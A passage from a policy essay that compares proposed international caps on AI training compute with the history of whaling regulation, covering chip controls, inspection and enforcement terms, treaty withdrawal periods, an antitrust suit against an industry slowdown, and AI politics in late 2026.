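On the other hand, a cap on training would still let companies sell the models they have. A data centre can switch from training to serving customers, whereas a factory ship was of little use for anything but whaling, so its owner had to keep whaling to pay for it. OpenAI also had an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion in that quarter. A company that spends heavily on new models because its rivals do might save money under a cap that applied to all of them.

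### A few suppliers

Anyone with a suitable ship could hunt whales on the high seas, but advanced AI chips come from a handful of companies. Scholefield and colleagues quote a description of compute as "detectable, excludable, and quantifiable". Vermeer finds that physical assets are far easier to govern than knowledge, and that effective controls mostly focus on physical assets.

The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues uses this bottleneck to attract members. Members could buy AI chips, subject to monitoring, but would not sell chips or chipmaking equipment to non-members. The Montreal Protocol likewise restricts trade in ozone-destroying chemicals with non-members, and every country has now joined. The IWC had no trade restrictions as strong as these, though a ban on imports from non-members helped end the *Sierra*'s hunting.

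Suppliers can refuse a buyer only if their governments want them to. A refusal also works slowly, because about 20 million advanced chips already exist and a country that has stockpiled them could keep training for several years. China is also building its own chip industry. If the United States and China were both in the agreement, they could probably deny chips to almost anyone else. If either left, the agreement would no longer cover a large part of the supply.

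Whaling had a bottleneck, as AI training does with chips, but governments did not use it. In the 1950s about twenty factory ships processed nearly the whole Antarctic catch, and they were easy to count, but the convention barred the IWC from limiting their number. Chips give a compute cap an advantage over whaling quotas only if the treaty gives someone the power to withhold them.

Another difference is that whale oil had little strategic value by the 1950s, whereas a government may believe that its security depends on having the best AI. That belief would give it more reason to cheat than any whaling country had, but might also lead it to accept stricter checks. Finke argues that governments agreed to unprecedented nuclear inspections because they were so afraid of nuclear war, and assumes that they would have to fear AI about as much before agreeing to limit it.

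### Punishing a violation

Under the draft agreement, if one party suspected another of cheating, the suspected country would have five days to explain itself. The Executive Council could then order an inspection of the suspected site, and the country would have to let inspectors in within 24 hours. This is far quicker than anything the IWC had.

However, the council can order an inspection only by consensus, so the United States or China could block an inspection of its own territory. To compensate, the draft lets both countries run their own intelligence operations and see all the data the agreement's technical staff collect.

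The strongest penalties need less agreement than an inspection does. The United States would need China's consent to inspect a Chinese data centre. But a party with credible evidence that someone is trying to build superintelligence in breach of the rules may, without the host country's consent, sabotage the project, seize the chips or bomb the data centre as a last resort. The council reviews the attack afterwards.

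Scher and colleagues cite precedents such as the Stuxnet computer virus that wrecked Iranian centrifuges, the Israeli and American air strikes on Iran in June 2025, and the bombing of Iraq in 1998. All of these targeted countries without nuclear weapons. An American threat to bomb China, or a Chinese threat to bomb the United States, would be much harder to believe. If either country broke the cap, the other would be more likely to stop observing it than to attack.

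The draft's designers also mention gentler methods that, unlike sanctions, would penalize a violation immediately. Each country could hold a switch that permanently disabled the other's chips, or new chips could need regular permission from several governments to keep running. Both methods require much more secure chips than exist today, and a hacker who got control of a switch could shut down a country's AI industry.

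A compute cap would also have to bind private companies. Pearce, in *Enforcing an AI Moratorium*, warns that a company could train a forbidden model in a country with lax rules and profit from it elsewhere. Aristotle Onassis did much the same when he sent a Panamanian ship to hunt whales. Pearce suggests borrowing from the International Criminal Court, which prosecutes individuals only when national courts fail to do so. An international body could act against a company if its government would not. But the court depends on governments to hand over suspects, and Pearce admits that its record is often criticized.

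### How quickly should a country be able to leave?

Finke recommends that a country should be able to leave a compute agreement on four months' notice if extraordinary events require it. The notice period is based on a scenario in which a country outside the agreement has acquired enough chips to train a model at the cap and is starting to build a data centre for them. The fastest such project so far took about four months, so a member that gave notice when construction began would be free to respond by the time the site opened.

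Scher and colleagues propose a twelve-month withdrawal period, during which the departing country would have to hand over its large chip clusters and chipmaking equipment or make them permanently unusable. Even after leaving, it would remain a possible target for sabotage or attack.

| Agreement | Notice | Who has left |
|---|---|---|
| Whaling convention | About six months | Several countries, most recently Japan |
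| Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty | Three months | North Korea, disputed by other parties |
| Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty | Six months | United States |
| Biological Weapons Convention | Three months | Nobody |
| Paris Agreement on climate | One year | United States, twice |
| Washington Naval Treaty | Two years | Japan |
| Finke's proposal | Four months | – |
| Scher and colleagues' draft | Twelve months | – |

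Most of the treaty examples come from Finke's survey. It lists the nuclear treaty's notice period as six months, but the treaty requires three. Long notice periods did not keep Japan in the naval treaty or the United States in the Paris Agreement. They mainly give the other members time to prepare.

Four months is little time for that. During the notice period, a company could order chips, prepare its data and test its methods on small runs, then start a large training run the day the period ended. A short notice period also makes it easier to threaten to leave. In 1959, threats to leave by Norway, the Netherlands and Japan helped to shift the IWC's attention from cutting the catch to dividing it.

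Twelve months would be safer for those who stay, but the duty to surrender chips looks unrealistic. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that it goes further than anything they readily found in earlier treaties. A great power that had decided it needed advanced AI for its security would be very unlikely to destroy its chips when it withdrew. If it expected others to insist on this, it might never join.

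Finke would not include a withdrawal clause if no outside country could build frontier AI, so the disagreement is mainly about outsiders. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States stopped alone, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries stopped, the next country would probably need a couple of years. If members firmly controlled chip sales, they could detect a challenger well before it reached the cap, and the case for a four-month exit would be much weaker.

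### A slowdown agreed between companies

AI companies could limit themselves without waiting for a treaty, but in the United States they might be sued for it. On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay urging the industry to slow down together and work more on safety. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of SpaceXAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind publicly agreed the same day. Six days later, four subscribers to the companies' chatbots sued all four firms, according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026).

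The plaintiffs argue that the companies illegally agreed to progress more slowly than competition would have forced them to, which makes a paid subscription worth less. They want to represent subscribers across the country. They do not object to the companies asking the government for regulation or an antitrust exemption.

Amodei had foreseen the problem and asked the government for "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Altman replied that the companies did not need to wait for one. The US Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) reports that most of the antitrust experts who answered its question opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators.

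The plaintiffs will have to show that there was a binding deal, and public statements of support fall short of that. But their worry is reasonable in principle. The whaling companies' 1932 agreement limited the catch to raise the price of whale oil, and any benefit to whales was incidental. A private compute cap could likewise protect the leading companies from competition, whatever its effect on safety.

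The suit also makes verification between companies riskier. To check one another's compute, rivals would have to exchange details of their chips and training plans, the kind of information antitrust lawyers tell competitors not to share. A cap set by law, with a public authority collecting the figures, would largely avoid both problems.

### The politics in late 2026

Such a law does not look close in the United States. Fortune reports that President Trump has rejected the calls for regulation and described efforts to limit AI as part of a "conspiracy". In September Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which has not become law. It would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, pause advanced AI development and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence, according to Reason's *Bernie Sanders'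 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (2026). Casar has since named a narrower ban, on AI that builds better AI, as a priority for the next Congress.

In a speech on 23 November, UN Secretary-General António Guterres called for a global framework for managing AI risks, with independent oversight, within a year (Al Jazeera, *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year*). The IWC lacked such oversight for its first two decades. But Guterres cannot impose the framework, so countries would have to negotiate it.

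Two weeks earlier, six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, had signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. They promised outside testing "where appropriate" and said they would share warnings about serious incidents. The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026) reports that the text has no deadlines and no common limits on risk. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. Even the 1946 whaling convention was stricter, because it set a numerical catch limit and included the main whaling countries.

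The ozone agreements also started modestly. The 1985 Vienna Convention committed governments to little more than research and cooperation, and the Montreal Protocol followed two years later. However, the United States and the Soviet Union signed the Vienna Convention at the outset, and the ozone layer was thinning slowly enough to allow two years of talks. Finke thinks AI is advancing too fast for that approach and wants the first agreement to cap compute immediately, leaving the conditions for relaxing the cap until later.
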